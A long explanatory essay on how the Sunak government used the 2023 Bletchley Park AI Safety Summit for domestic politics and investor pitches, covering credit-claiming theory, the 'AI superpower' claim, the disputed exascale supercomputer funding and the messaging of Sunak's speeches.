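# How the Sunak government used the 2023 Bletchley Park AI Safety Summit in British politics

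## What was the Bletchley summit, and why did it matter to Sunak politically?

The AI Safety Summit was an international conference on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) that the British government hosted on 1 and 2 November 2023. It is usually called the Bletchley summit because it took place at Bletchley Park, the Buckinghamshire estate where British codebreakers worked in the Second World War. Ministers from more than two dozen countries met AI company executives, academics and campaigners there to discuss "frontier AI", the government's term for the most capable general-purpose AI models.

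Rishi Sunak, the Conservative prime minister, called the summit and staked some of his reputation on it. He had to fight a general election within about a year, and polls suggested he would lose badly. So his government used the summit for domestic politics as well as diplomacy, presenting it to investors as a reason to put money into Britain and to voters as a reason to trust him with the country's future.

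### From Washington to Bletchley Park

Sunak announced the summit on 7 June 2023, while visiting Washington to meet President Joe Biden. ChatGPT had been public for about six months, and a week earlier dozens of experts had warned that AI might endanger humanity as pandemics or nuclear weapons do. The UK government promised in *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* that the guests would agree measures to evaluate and monitor the gravest risks. It also said that leaving the European Union let Britain act faster, and that Sunak had met the chief executives of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street in May. The summit did not produce the global regulator based in Britain or the research centre in the style of CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, that were among the more ambitious early hopes reported in ITV News' *UK to host first global summit on AI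 safety, Rishi Sunak announces* (2023).

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which Sunak had created that February, organised the summit. The government announced the venue on 24 August in *Iconic Bletchley Park to host UK AI Safety Summit in early November*. It justified the choice by noting that Alan Turing had worked at Bletchley, as had Jack Good and Donald Michie, codebreakers who later wrote extensively on AI. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, said the backdrop would "reaffirm our historic leadership" in overseeing new technology. Sunak's two representatives, the technology investor Matt Clifford and the senior official Jonathan Black, had less than three months to win other governments' support.

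About 150 people attended, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Donelan ran the first day, when delegates held roundtables on the misuse of AI, the loss of human control over it, and what companies and governments should each do. On the second day Sunak met a smaller group of leaders and executives. British officials described the countries in this group as having "shared values", and Quartz's *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance* (2023) noted that China did not attend. Elon Musk also came, and The Irish News' *Who is and is not coming to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) had reported beforehand that he and Sunak would hold a streamed conversation that evening.

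The companies on the UK government's official list, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), included OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, as well as the Chinese firms Alibaba and Tencent. Political attendance was more mixed. Kamala Harris, the American vice president, attended, as did Ursula von der Leyen, the head of the European Commission, and António Guterres, the head of the United Nations. Joe Biden, Justin Trudeau, Olaf Scholz and Emmanuel Macron did not. The Week's *Will Rishi Sunak's AI summit be a success?* reported that No 10, the prime minister's office, denied that the absences were a "snub".

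The government published the main agreements as the delegates reached them, the joint statement in *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) and the testing plan in *Safety Testing* (2023). The results were these:

- Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration, a non-binding statement that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and that governments should work together on the risks.
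- Ten countries (not China) and the EU agreed with leading AI companies to collaborate on testing new models before and after release.
- The governments present backed a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI, with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio in the chair.
- Britain launched the AI Safety Institute (AISI), a permanent public body for testing models, to replace the temporary Frontier AI Taskforce.
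- South Korea and France agreed to host further summits.

None of this was legally binding, and Quartz pointed out that binding rules were never among the summit's goals. By the chair's account, some delegates argued that voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal footing, and others argued that governments might in certain cases presume a model dangerous until its developer proved it safe. The delegates left these ideas for later meetings.

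### A prime minister short of time

Sunak had taken office in October 2022, when Conservative MPs made him party leader after Liz Truss's seven-week premiership collapsed. He had never won a general election as leader. The Independent's *Rishi Sunak faces biggest Labour poll lead in 25 years* reported that the Conservatives then stood at 20% in an average of a week's polls and Labour at 53%. The UK government's *Prime Minister outlines his five key priorities for 2023* (2023) lists the five pledges he made on 4 January 2023: to halve inflation, grow the economy, get the national debt falling, bring down hospital waiting lists, and pass laws to stop people crossing the Channel in small boats. He invited voters to hold him to account for them.

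By the time of the summit, a common estimate put Sunak about 18 points behind Labour, at the low end of the range. YouGov's *Voting Intention* (2023) had Labour ahead by 48% to 24% in the last week of October, and a YouGov poll that ended on the summit's first day had it ahead by 44% to 23%. Pollsters differed on how far he had recovered since taking office. In Ipsos' *Britons more likely to trust Keir Starmer than Rishi Sunak* (2023), the company's director of politics, Keiran Pedley, put the deficit at 21 points when Sunak took over and 20 points a year later.

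Sunak tried to restart his premiership at the Conservative conference in Manchester on 4 October. The Independent's *UK Prime Minister Rishi Sunak rallies his Conservatives* called it his first and "possibly last" conference speech as leader before the election. In the text published by the Conservative Party, he attacked thirty years of politics that rewarded "the easy decision, not the right one". This was an awkward line because his party had governed for the last thirteen of those years. He cancelled the Birmingham to Manchester section of HS2, the high-speed railway planned from London, and proposed raising the legal age for buying cigarettes by one year every year. His slogan was "Long-term decisions for a brighter future".

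The Institute for Government's *Will the electorate believe in Rishi Sunak's magical thinking?* observed that voters could judge the five pledges by election day, whereas many of the conference announcements concerned the years after it. AI safety was also a long-term issue. When Sunak gave his main speech on AI at the Royal Society on 26 October, the party slogan was displayed behind him, and in his closing statement at Bletchley he called facing the dangers of AI "the right and responsible long-term decision". The summit had been in preparation since June, so the relaunch cannot explain why he called it, but by November he had made it part of the relaunch.

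### Credit-claiming, and why a summit suits it

Political scientists call this kind of activity credit claiming. The term comes from David Mayhew's 1974 study *Congress*, which assumed that American legislators want above all to win re-election and divided what they do to that end into three activities. Advertising spreads a politician's name, and position taking means saying things that voters like to hear. Credit claiming means acting so that people believe the politician is "personally responsible" for a government action they approve of. Voters reward this because they infer that someone who can make good things happen will make more of them happen if kept in office.

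Mayhew's typical example was a dam. Voters can see it, they expect their representative to get such projects for their district, and they may credit a member of Congress with a dam he had nothing to do with. Credit for larger achievements is harder to claim. Mayhew thought hardly anyone would believe a member of Congress who said "I am responsible for passing a bill to curb inflation". Hundreds of colleagues had a hand in the bill, and an ordinary voter has no easy way to find out who did what.

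Hosting a summit removes some of these obstacles. A prime minister, unlike a member of Congress, is not one of 535 legislators, and the host chooses the date, the venue, the guest list and the order of speakers. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) emphasised his own role. He said of the need to face AI's dangers, "That is why I called this Summit," described the expert panel as something he had proposed, and said the new testing partnership rested on a decision he had taken "along with" Harris. Voters could see that the summit had taken place, as they can see a new dam. But its chief benefit was protection from a catastrophe that might never come, so they could not check by 2024 whether Sunak had delivered it.

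Even small claims about the summit were hard to check. Sunak said that every nation represented there had signed the Declaration. New Zealand was on the government's list of confirmed attendees on 31 October, yet it joined the Declaration only in October 2024. Perhaps its delegates never came, or came and did not sign, but viewers at home could not tell. A week after the summit, ministers told Parliament that it had "firmly established the UK as a global leader on AI safety" (UK Parliament, *Update on the AI Safety Summit*, 2023), which is more a judgement than a checkable fact.

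The difficulty of checking claims also works against the politician, because in Mayhew's account voters who can't tell true claims from empty ones sensibly doubt them all. Sunak had to share the credit too, since the US government announced its own AI safety institute in the same week. Mayhew expected claims about large matters to work better on small audiences that follow a subject closely and have money or influence. For AI in 2023, that would mean investors and company heads more than voters.

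Later research supports his caution. *Credit Claiming and Accountability* (2025), which drew on large surveys of American legislators' constituents, ruled out even a small gain in approval from credit-claiming. It explains that most voters never hear the claims, since perhaps 1–5% of constituents follow their legislator on social media or take the newsletter. A summit on the evening news reaches far more people, so the finding applies only partly. But *The political and economic consequences of the summit diplomatic activity*, a dissertation on American presidents, found that summits could raise approval only slightly and briefly.

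The closest British precedent is the April 2009 London summit of the G20 group of large economies, which Gordon Brown hosted during the financial crisis. Brown, like Sunak, had become prime minister between elections. Other leaders praised him warmly, and Dobson (2024), in *G20 summitry beyond global governance*, records that some observers saw the summit as the peak of his premiership. Brown could not turn the praise into votes, and he lost power in May 2010.

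### What observers thought he wanted

Just before the summit, Chris Smyth, Whitehall editor of The Times, wrote that Sunak wanted it to do three things, "and only one of them has much to do with artificial intelligence". According to The Week's summary of his analysis, these were to push the extreme risks of AI up the world's agenda, to show that Britain had recovered from its "post-Brexit meltdown", and to gain from what Smyth called "raw politics".

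There is decent evidence that Sunak was concerned about AI. Two weeks before the summit, Milligan and Deutsch (2023), in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable*, reported that he was pressing other governments to accept the phrase "catastrophic harm". The Declaration came close to it, though wording in a communiqué wins few votes. He also invited China, against the wishes of foreign-policy hawks in his own party, arguing that a serious safety strategy had to include every leading AI power. Neither choice seems to have been made only with the polls in mind.

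The wish to restore Britain's standing is just as easy to document, since the first press release mentioned Brexit. The Spectator's *Sunak's AI summit has achieved little on its own* (2023) also tied Britain's place in the AI debate to national identity after Brexit.

Smyth used "raw politics" to mean the hope that hosting world leaders to discuss a subject most voters did not understand would make Sunak look like a tech-savvy leader ready for difficult long-term decisions. This fits Mayhew's theory that a politician facing defeat with his old positions does well to gamble on new ones.

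Josh Self (2023), in *After the AI summit, Rishi Sunak has a potential legacy to cite*, an article for Politics.co.uk, suggested that the summit could give Sunak a legacy even if he lost the election. Theresa May had her net-zero target, and Boris Johnson could point to Brexit, the Covid vaccine and Ukraine. Self thought Sunak, so far behind in the polls, could be forgiven for looking past the election to how he would be remembered. He also thought that Sunak's reluctance to regulate AI gave him a dividing line with Labour.

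In *Rishi Sunak's AI summit is a bold gamble*, Matthew Gill (2023) of the Institute for Government, a think tank, accepted much of this. He acknowledged that Sunak might see the summit as his best chance of a legacy and a "welcome distraction" from problems at home, which could explain the rush to hold it before Britain had settled its own rules on AI. But he argued that Sunak "should also be taken at his word" that the subject mattered, particularly since the summit was unlikely to win many votes.

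Gill's argument is a good one against the view that Sunak was only after votes. It is weaker against the legacy motive, which doesn't depend on votes, and against the speculation that Sunak might one day want a job in Silicon Valley, which Gill (2023) repeated after the summit in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*. It also assumes that No 10 shared Gill's low estimate of the electoral gain, and the slogan behind Sunak at the Royal Society suggests that somebody hoped for more. Most likely, Sunak's concern was real and his party's needs shaped how he presented it.

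### Timeline, April 2023 to July 2024

- 24 April 2023: The government announced £100 million for the Foundation Model Taskforce, which it later renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce.
- 7 June 2023: Sunak announced the summit on his visit to Washington.
- 24 August 2023: The government named Bletchley Park as the venue.
- 4 October 2023: Sunak gave his "long-term decisions" speech to the Conservative conference.
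- 26 October 2023: Sunak spoke on AI at the Royal Society and announced the AI Safety Institute.
- 1–2 November 2023: Delegates met at Bletchley Park, and Sunak interviewed Musk on the second evening.
- 21–22 May 2024: Britain and South Korea hosted the follow-up summit in Seoul. On its second day Sunak called a general election.
- 4 July 2024: Labour won the election, and Sunak left office the next day.

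## What did the government tell investors about Britain as an "AI superpower"?

In 2023 British ministers told investors that Britain ranked third in the world for AI, behind the United States and China, and that it would win more companies and jobs by leading on safety. Sunak inherited the ranking and the phrase "AI superpower" from Boris Johnson's government, but the emphasis on safety came with the summit.

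### Where the phrase came from

Johnson's ministers made the phrase part of government policy in September 2021. Their *National AI Strategy* (2021) opened with a ten-year plan "to make Britain a global AI superpower", but its executive summary described the country as one already, stating that it "is a global superpower in AI". Ministers could therefore point to existing strength when they courted companies and to unfinished work when they announced new spending. The press release for the launch, *New ten-year plan to make the UK a global AI superpower*, gave international investment as one of the strategy's purposes.

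According to the strategy, progress in AI depended on access to people, data, finance and computing power. The government also wanted Britain to have the world's "most trusted and pro-innovation system for AI governance". Safety was a minor concern. In a summary of almost forty planned actions, one was to make the government more aware of AI safety and another was to study how public bodies could "mitigate catastrophic risks".

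Sunak widened the ambition to cover science and technology in general. When he created DSIT in February 2023, he wrote in the foreword to *Making Government Deliver for the British People* that the department would help "the most ambitious entrepreneurs" turn discoveries into companies. A month later his government set out to cement Britain's place as a "science and technology superpower by 2030". In a comment piece for the Institute for Government, *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, Dunlop argued that the new department sent a strong political signal, abroad as well as at home, about which industries Britain wanted. She added that business and scientists had welcomed it warmly.

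At this stage the government's main offer to AI companies was light regulation. On 29 March 2023 it published a white paper proposing that existing regulators supervise AI without new legal powers. In her foreword to the paper (UK government, 2023), the minister Michelle Donelan repeated the "superpower by 2030" goal. She told MPs the same day that Britain was "third in the world for AI research and development" (Donelan, 2023, *2023 Statement on the Artificial Intelligence Regulation White Paper*). *Artificial intelligence regulation in the United Kingdom* (Roberts, Babuta and colleagues, 2023) listed making Britain an "AI superpower" among the white paper's purposes, alongside supporting innovation and dealing with risks.

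### From safety to jobs

Sunak made his case to founders and investors on 12 June 2023, when he opened London Tech Week, an annual industry conference. He had announced the summit in Washington five days earlier. No 10 released extracts in advance, so Rushton's *UK must lead world into AI future and tackle its risks* reported the main line before the speech. Sunak wanted to make Britain "not just the intellectual home but the geographical home, of global AI safety regulation". Reuters' *UK PM Sunak pitches Britain as future home for AI regulation* (2023) treated the speech as a pitch for London as a technology hub.

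In *PM London Tech Week speech*, Sunak (2023) said the most important reason to choose Britain was "leadership", meaning that founders could trust his government to understand what they were trying to do. He said that Britain had created 134 "unicorns" (start-ups worth more than $1 billion) in ten years and attracted more technology investment than France and Germany combined. He promised easier stock-market listings and changes to pension rules that would free up private capital.

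He also used company news as proof. HSBC was launching a bank for technology firms, which Sunak linked to his government's rescue of Silicon Valley Bank's British business that spring. Google had put its whole AI division under Demis Hassabis, a Briton, at Google DeepMind in London. The leading developers Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to give the government early or priority access to their models for safety research.

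In June, Sunak had presented safety as something a leading AI country had to take care of, but in his Royal Society speech on 26 October he presented it as a way to become one. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023), he mostly addressed voters, but he made an argument for investors throughout. Only the companies building AI were testing it, he said, and competition gave them a reason to hurry. If the government could test the models itself, people would have "peace of mind" about the technology, and a country that people trusted on safety would attract the companies. Sunak said that "the future of AI is safe AI" and predicted that leading in it would attract "even more of the new jobs and investment".

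He then listed Britain's existing advantages:

- It was "third in the world for tech, behind only the US and China".
- It was the best place in Europe to raise capital, and all the leading AI companies had chosen it for their European headquarters.
- It had "the most pro-investment tax regime" and "the most pro-entrepreneur visa regime".
- The government was investing almost £1 billion in a supercomputer and £2.5 billion in quantum computers.

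These are reasons to start a technology company in Britain, and Sunak made a similar case for British enterprise to Musk a week later. Low taxes and easy visas would appeal to a founder whether or not the government tested AI models, so they are not evidence that safety attracts investment. Sunak also promised to make the new institute's work "available to the world", so a company in California could benefit as much as one in London. OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed to share their models while keeping their headquarters in San Francisco.

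A weaker version of the argument is more plausible. Testing models would bring specialists to London and put ministers in regular contact with the heads of AI companies, which might lead to some investment. Joanna Shields, the chief executive of Benevolent AI, told Rushton's newspaper that she was "delighted" Britain was taking the subject seriously and hoped it would lead on regulation. But Benevolent AI was already British, so her support doesn't show whether foreign companies would come.

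The government's wish to make Britain the home of AI regulation was also in some tension with its reluctance to regulate. In October Sunak said Britain would "not rush to regulate", arguing that nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet understand. That position is defensible if testing comes first and laws later. It also let him offer voters protection and companies freedom from new rules.

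### Why Bletchley Park suited the story

Ministers also treated the venue as evidence. In the UK government press release that named Bletchley Park as the venue, Sunak said that Britain had "long been home to the transformative technologies of the future", and James Cleverly, the foreign secretary, traced the origins of modern AI to the site. LBC's *'No better place' than Bletchley Park to host world's first AI safety* quoted Donelan as saying, in the week of the summit, that wartime work there "opened the door to the new information age" and that the summit would "open the door to a new age of AI". She also promised a permanent exhibition about the summit. According to Bletchley Park (2023), the trust that runs the site, workers put up temporary buildings for the delegates and repaired the mansion.

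The choice of Bletchley Park had a basis in history. According to an Associated Press report in Newsday, Turing built on work by Polish codebreakers to develop the bombe, a machine for breaking Germany's Enigma cipher. Bletchley's scientists also built Colossus, the first programmable digital computer, to read messages between Hitler and his generals. The historian Chris Smith told the AP that this work undoubtedly sped up the development of computing, though nobody can prove how much it shortened the war.

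Smith also thought that a myth had grown up that a few eccentric "boffins" won the war with wool and wire. Almost 10,000 people worked at Bletchley, three-quarters of them women, and he compared it to a factory and "a massive civil service bureaucracy". Bletchley is an awkward symbol for a government promoting private enterprise, because it was a large public organisation that built its own machines. Its staff also kept their work secret for decades, which does not help to start an industry. In 2023, by contrast, private companies were building the leading AI models, and Google owned the most famous AI laboratory in London.

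Powell and McKelvey's *AI policymaking as drama* describes AI policy in Britain and Canada as a performance with stages, roles and ghosts. Drawing on their own participation in consultations, they find that hype and a sense of inevitability come to dominate such exercises, although experts can still contribute something useful. Bletchley fits this description well, with a famous house as the stage and Turing as a ghost. But governments also stage events they take seriously, so the comparison with drama is more useful for explaining why ministers talked so much about codebreakers than for judging whether their policy was sound.

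### What "third in the world" measured

The claim to third place sounds like a single ranking. Ministers in fact attached it to different things at different times.

| Date | Who made the claim | What Britain was third in |
|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | UK government | Private investment in AI companies in 2020 |
| March 2023 | Donelan | AI research and development |
| June 2023 | Sunak | Unicorns created over ten years, not only in AI |
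| October 2023 | Sunak | "Tech", with no measure given |

Each claim may have been accurate, and investment and unicorns do matter to investors. But a country can do well on both while doing little advanced AI research, and "tech" includes online banks and food-delivery apps as well as language models. A country can also rank third and still be a long way behind the two far larger countries above it.

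The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of large technology companies, examined the claim in a 2024 essay on British industrial policy. It accepted that Britain had a "best of the rest" position on some "relatively narrow" measures, such as the number of AI start-ups and citations of research papers. But much of the research strength came from DeepMind. Citing the Financial Times, the institute put Britain's share of citations in the top 100 recent AI papers at 7.2%, or 1.9% without DeepMind.

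Britain did much worse on computing power. It had 1.4% of the world's capacity and had fallen from third place in 2005 to tenth, behind Italy, Russia and Finland. This was a serious weakness in 2023 because training frontier models took enormous amounts of computing power. DeepMind had given access to computers as a reason for its 2014 sale to Google.

More broadly, AI Now objected to the goal itself. It argued that British governments had treated AI as an arms race and assumed that a bigger industry would automatically benefit the public, without ever deciding what kind of industry they wanted. In its view, Silicon Valley companies had therefore set the direction of British AI development. The essay quoted the investor Ian Hogarth, who later chaired Sunak's AI taskforce, wondering in 2018 whether the government should have blocked the sale of DeepMind.

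Foreign ownership is a serious problem for someone who wants Britain to control the technology, and the word "superpower" suggests control. An investor might not mind, because the chance to sell a company to Google gives founders a good reason to start one. AI Now's criticism therefore weakens the "superpower" label more than the case for investing in Britain.

Critch and Luke (2025), in *A Critical Appraisal of Labour's AI Agenda*, wrote about the government that followed Sunak's, but they blamed the problems it inherited on nearly a decade of "hyperactive incrementalism", meaning frequent, small policy changes. In their view, these changes had left Britain with fragmented institutions and weak infrastructure. They listed computing capacity, energy, data quality, skills and the slow spread of AI through the economy as obstacles. AI Now made a similar diagnosis, citing a count of 11 growth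 plans or economic strategies since 2010, under nine business secretaries and seven chancellors. Sunak took office late in this sequence and could not have repaired the damage in a year, but his promise of a supercomputer turned out to be another example of the pattern.

### The supercomputer money

Sunak ended his London Tech Week speech with a story about Charles Babbage, who wrote to the chancellor in the 1830s to thank him for funding the difference engine, a mechanical forerunner of the computer. Sunak praised the government of the day for backing it for a decade. He did not mention that ministers later withdrew the money and Babbage never finished the machine.

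The "almost a billion pounds" in his October speech came from the March 2023 Budget. A review of Britain's computing needs, promised in the 2021 strategy, had recommended a much larger machine. Jeremy Hunt, the chancellor, told MPs that "AI needs computing horsepower" and committed around £900 million, as Computing's *UK pledges £900 million towards exascale supercomputer* reported. The Budget document was more cautious and made the investment "subject to the usual business case processes", as quoted in *UK Exascale comes a big step closer* from EPCC, the University of Edinburgh supercomputing centre that hoped to run the machine.

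The £900 million also covered two separate projects, as shown in *Preferred location for new supercomputer announced* by UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of research. One was an "exascale" supercomputer, capable of a billion billion calculations a second. The other was the AI Research Resource, a set of computers for AI researchers. The government later put the cost of the exascale machine at £800 million, which suggests that only about £100 million of the original sum was for the AI computers. In October Sunak described the whole amount as an investment in "a supercomputer".

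Within days of the Budget, an MP asked which department would provide the money, and the science minister, George Freeman, did not name one. In the official answer, reproduced on Parallel Parliament's web page *ICT* (2023), he repeated that the spending needed business case approval and promised details later. A timeline by EPCC's director, Mark Parsons (2025), shows that a working group had drafted a business case in 2019 but that UKRI's formal approvals began only in March 2023, the month of Hunt's announcement. The government named Edinburgh as its preferred site that October, and the university spent £31 million on a building.

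In August 2024, within a month of taking office, Labour shelved £1.3 billion of promised spending, including £800 million for the Edinburgh machine and £500 million for the AI Research Resource, according to the BBC's *Government shelves £1.3bn UK tech and AI plans*. Sunak could not have been referring to the £500 million at the Royal Society, because his government added it in the Autumn Statement, after the summit, as Computer Weekly noted. City AM's *Government cancels £1.3bn in AI funding as spending cuts bite* reported that a further £300 million for the AI Research Resource was already in place and would still be spent. By March 2025 the resource consisted of two machines, Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge. Lord Vallance, a minister, said in Parallel Parliament's *ICT* (2025) that both would be fully running by the summer.

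The parties still disagreed about whether the £800 million had ever existed. Peter Kyle, Labour's technology secretary, told a House of Lords committee that he had cut nothing "because the programme did not exist in the first place". Times Higher Education's *Kyle* (2024) reported his complaint that nobody could show him any document from the department confirming the funding. In Parallel Parliament's *ICT* (2024), his junior minister Feryal Clark said that Hunt had announced the project but that "no new funding was allocated for it".

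In response, Andrew Griffith, his Conservative opposite number, told MPs that UKRI was delivering the project from a budget of nearly £9 billion a year, and that Donelan had written to UKRI's chief executive to say the project was a priority (Parallel Parliament, *All 1 Debates between Dawn Butler and Andrew Griffith*, 2024). He also told the BBC that officials had expected the department to underspend that year. In May 2025, his colleague Alan Mak still insisted to Kyle that the project was "fully funded" (Parallel Parliament, *Oral Answers to Questions*, 2025).

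The two accounts are more compatible than the parties suggested. Clark said there was no new money, and Griffith argued that UKRI would find the money in its existing budget, which the Conservatives planned to increase if they won the election. An underspend in one year would not have guaranteed funding for a machine that took several years to build. The project most likely had political support, a site and a place in UKRI's plans, but no money set aside. Sunak could fairly have called it a plan, but he told investors and voters that "we're investing" in it.

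Coveney and Highfield (2024), in *The UK can't continue its shambolic stop-go approach to supercomputing*, called the promise a government "hallucination". They said that it had never been clear where all the money would come from, and that the United States, China, Japan and others had spent more than a decade preparing for exascale computers. But they did not want Labour to abandon the idea. Industry reacted badly to the cancellation, and the technology founder Barney Hussey-Yeo warned that it might push entrepreneurs towards the United States. In June 2025 Labour reversed its decision, and Times Higher Education's *Chancellor restores £750 million fund for Edinburgh supercomputer* (2025) reported that Edinburgh would get up to £750 million. In the little over two years since the Budget, investors had heard the government promise, cancel and restore the project.

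### The case for the claim

Sunak's government still had a good deal to show investors. In August 2023 it said that AI employed more than 50,000 people in Britain and contributed £3.7 billion to the economy. That was less than 0.2% of national output, but the industry was young, and the technology sector around it was far larger. The BBC cited an estimate by the network Tech Nation that the whole sector was worth $1.1 trillion (£863 billion) in early 2024.

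London was also home to Google DeepMind, one of the world's best AI laboratories, and three frontier developers had agreed to let Sunak's government study their models, which few other governments could claim. Even AI Now credited ministers with a "shrewd assessment" of Britain's assets, including strong universities, a large cluster of companies and public data held by the National Health Service. It also thought highly of the country's privacy and competition regulators, and saw technical expertise in the Frontier AI Taskforce and the AISI.

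Sunak could therefore have confidently made a more modest claim. Britain was probably the best place in Europe to start an AI company, and its government took the subject seriously. Investors choosing between London, Paris and Berlin would have found that useful. "Superpower" implied something closer to parity with the United States and China, but Britain was behind Finland in computing power.

### The phrase after Sunak

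Sunak did not use the words "AI superpower" in his London Tech Week or Royal Society speeches, though he made much the same claim by citing the rankings. The phrase outlasted his government. In July 2024 Labour asked Matt Clifford, who had helped organise the Bletchley summit for Sunak, to write a plan for AI. When Keir Starmer launched the plan in January 2025, he too promised to make Britain an AI superpower. His government presented AI more as a source of growth than as a danger, but the pitch to investors changed little. *Liz Kendall's speech to London Tech Week*, in June 2026, described Britain as "uniquely placed to thrive and prosper in the age of AI". Later that year a new Labour prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up DSIT, the department that Sunak had created to make Britain a technology superpower by 2030.

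Sunak used the phrase again in March 2026, at an event that India's High Commission hosted in London. Business Standard's *India, Britain are global AI superpowers, says former UK PM Rishi Sunak* reported that he based the description of both countries on the Stanford AI Index, an annual survey by Stanford University. When he was prime minister, his government's main evidence of Britain's standing had been its third place. He still called Britain a superpower in 2026, although he acknowledged that India had recently overtaken it in the ranking.

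## How was the summit pitched to voters, and how did the parties respond?

Sunak presented the summit to voters as proof that he would keep them safe from a technology few of them understood, and that he took decisions for the long term. Labour backed most of what he did at Bletchley but attacked him for planning no law on AI. Several senior Conservatives objected to his decision to invite China.

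### The speech of 26 October

Sunak set out his case at the Royal Society in London six days before the summit opened. *AI Safety Summit Diary* (Neff, 2023) mentions Ottoline Leyser, the head of UKRI, and Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, among the guests. But Sunak was mainly talking to people outside the room. He addressed "you" throughout and twice promised a better future to "you and your children".

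Sunak began by contrasting the "easy speech", about the opportunities of AI, with the "right speech", which dealt with people's fears. As an example of the opportunities, he mentioned Moorfields Eye Hospital, which he had visited that morning. Staff there were building a model to predict heart attacks, strokes or Parkinson's from a picture of the eye. Later he promised to do "the right thing, not the easy thing", and he defended the invitation to China in almost the same words. At his party's conference he had attacked politicians who took "the easy decision", and he now presented himself as the exception.

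Sunak's main promise was safety. He used the phrase "peace of mind" three times and "keep you safe" or "keeping you safe" five times. He told listeners that Britain was "doing far more than other countries" to protect them, and cited the £100 million taskforce, its expert recruits and the access to models that companies had granted. This was fair evidence of effort, but it was impossible to say whether the effort had made anyone safer.

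Sunak warned that AI could make chemical and biological weapons easier to build, that terrorists, fraudsters and child abusers could use it, and that in the most extreme case humanity might lose control of it. He then read out the experts' statement from May that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. He quickly added that people did not need to be "losing sleep" over this, that he did not want to be "alarmist", and that some experts thought it would never happen.

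In *Sunak sounds the alarm on AI*, an article for The Spectator, Heale (2023) suggested the nickname "Dr Doom" for Sunak, based on certain passages of his speech. But the speech's warning and its reassurance don't contradict each other. A government can prepare for an unlikely disaster without wanting every household to worry about it, as governments do for nuclear accidents. The warning made AI seem serious enough to need a prime minister's attention, and the reassurance presented Sunak as in control of the problem. The warning, however, spread more easily than the reassurance. The Independent headed its video of the speech with the extinction risk, attributed the comparison with nuclear war to Sunak himself, and left out his advice not to lose sleep over AI.

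The speech built up to an appeal for trust. Near the end, Sunak refused to put "short-term demands ahead of the long-term interest of the country" and told listeners "you can trust me to make the right long-term decisions", which would give them and their children "a better future". The wording closely followed the Conservative slogan, "Long-term decisions for a brighter future".

Sunak had revealed the slogan in September, when he announced a retreat on green policies. O'Grady (2023), in *Don't let Rishi ruin it! Let's make political slogans great again*, called it a mouthful and thought Sunak was doing the opposite, taking short-term decisions to win an election. Left Foot Forward, a left-wing website, noted in *The five worst Tory slogans* (2023) that it was on his podium at the Manchester conference, and argued that people with rising bills and crumbling schools wanted action at once.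 Both critics were unfriendly, but they had noticed a real weakness. Sunak was asking for credit now for benefits that would arrive later, which was harder to do on hospital waiting lists than on AI, where hardly anyone expected results by the election.

The claim that the slogan appeared behind Sunak at the lectern rests on one source, the Institute for Government's description of a photograph of the speech, which it used to illustrate Gill's article on the summit. If the description is right, Sunak stood in front of a party slogan to give an official speech, which his office then published on the government's website. The wording of the speech links it to the slogan even if the description is wrong.

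Ministers and supporters repeated the government's lines. Officials described the new body as "giving the British people peace of mind" in the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. Evans (2023), a Conservative MP whom No 10 had invited to the speech, told constituents that "the future of AI is safe AI". A blogger, chris4copeland (2023), combined "peace of mind" with "long-term decisions" in the four short paragraphs of *The way forward on AI, continued* and referred to the government as "we". The post reads like a prepared briefing for supporters, though it is not clear who wrote it. Sunak kept to the same theme on the summit's first evening, when LBC's *We owe it to our children to grip AI risks 'early enough'* (2023) reported his message that the world owed action to younger generations.

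Heale had heard that some in No 10 thought Sunak could score "political wins" on technology because he talked about it fluently and other politicians did not. Heale also saw a change of style from Boris Johnson, who preferred cheerful boosterism, to Sunak, who liked to be the one telling people "hard truths".

### The closing statement at Bletchley

A week later, on 2 November, Sunak closed the summit with a similar-sounding statement for a different audience. He mentioned "peace of mind" only once, this time for "people", whom the government would keep safe. The text does not contain the words "you" or "extinction". He spoke instead of "the most extreme risks of even losing control of AI completely", one item in a list that began with bias and misinformation.

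In October, Sunak had asked voters to trust him on the coming summit. In November, after it had taken place, he said its achievements would "tip the balance in favour of humanity" and hoped it had left "an extraordinary legacy of hope and opportunity for our children". He again mentioned children and the "long-term decision", as he had in October, but he was now addressing other leaders and historians as much as voters.

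The statement did not mention regulation. When journalists raised the subject at the press conference, Sunak acknowledged that "binding" rules would probably be necessary one day but said governments should move quickly without them for now, according to a Press Association report carried by LBC, *Labour vows to force firms developing powerful AI to meet requirements* (2023).

### Why the government's view of the risks changed

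The extinction warning would have looked out of place in government policy seven months earlier. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI regulation, traces the change. In 2022 ministers told regulators to concentrate on "high-risk concerns rather than hypothetical or low risks". The white paper of March 2023 kept the rule that Britain should regulate "the use of AI rather than the technology itself". Its drafters saw that foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind products like ChatGPT, might disrupt this approach, but they thought it "premature" to act on them because doing so might stifle innovation.

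The government said the facts had changed. Matt Clifford, Sunak's summit representative, explained how to MPs six days after the summit closed, in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). OpenAI had finished GPT-4, the model behind the paid version of ChatGPT, in the summer of 2022, at a rumoured cost of $60 million. Clifford expected companies to release models in 2024 that had cost 10 to 100 times as much. He said more spending produced more capable models, but not even the developers could predict what a new model would be able to do, and by default almost anyone would be able to use it. He said Sunak had concluded in the summer of 2023 that the world was in "the calm before the storm".

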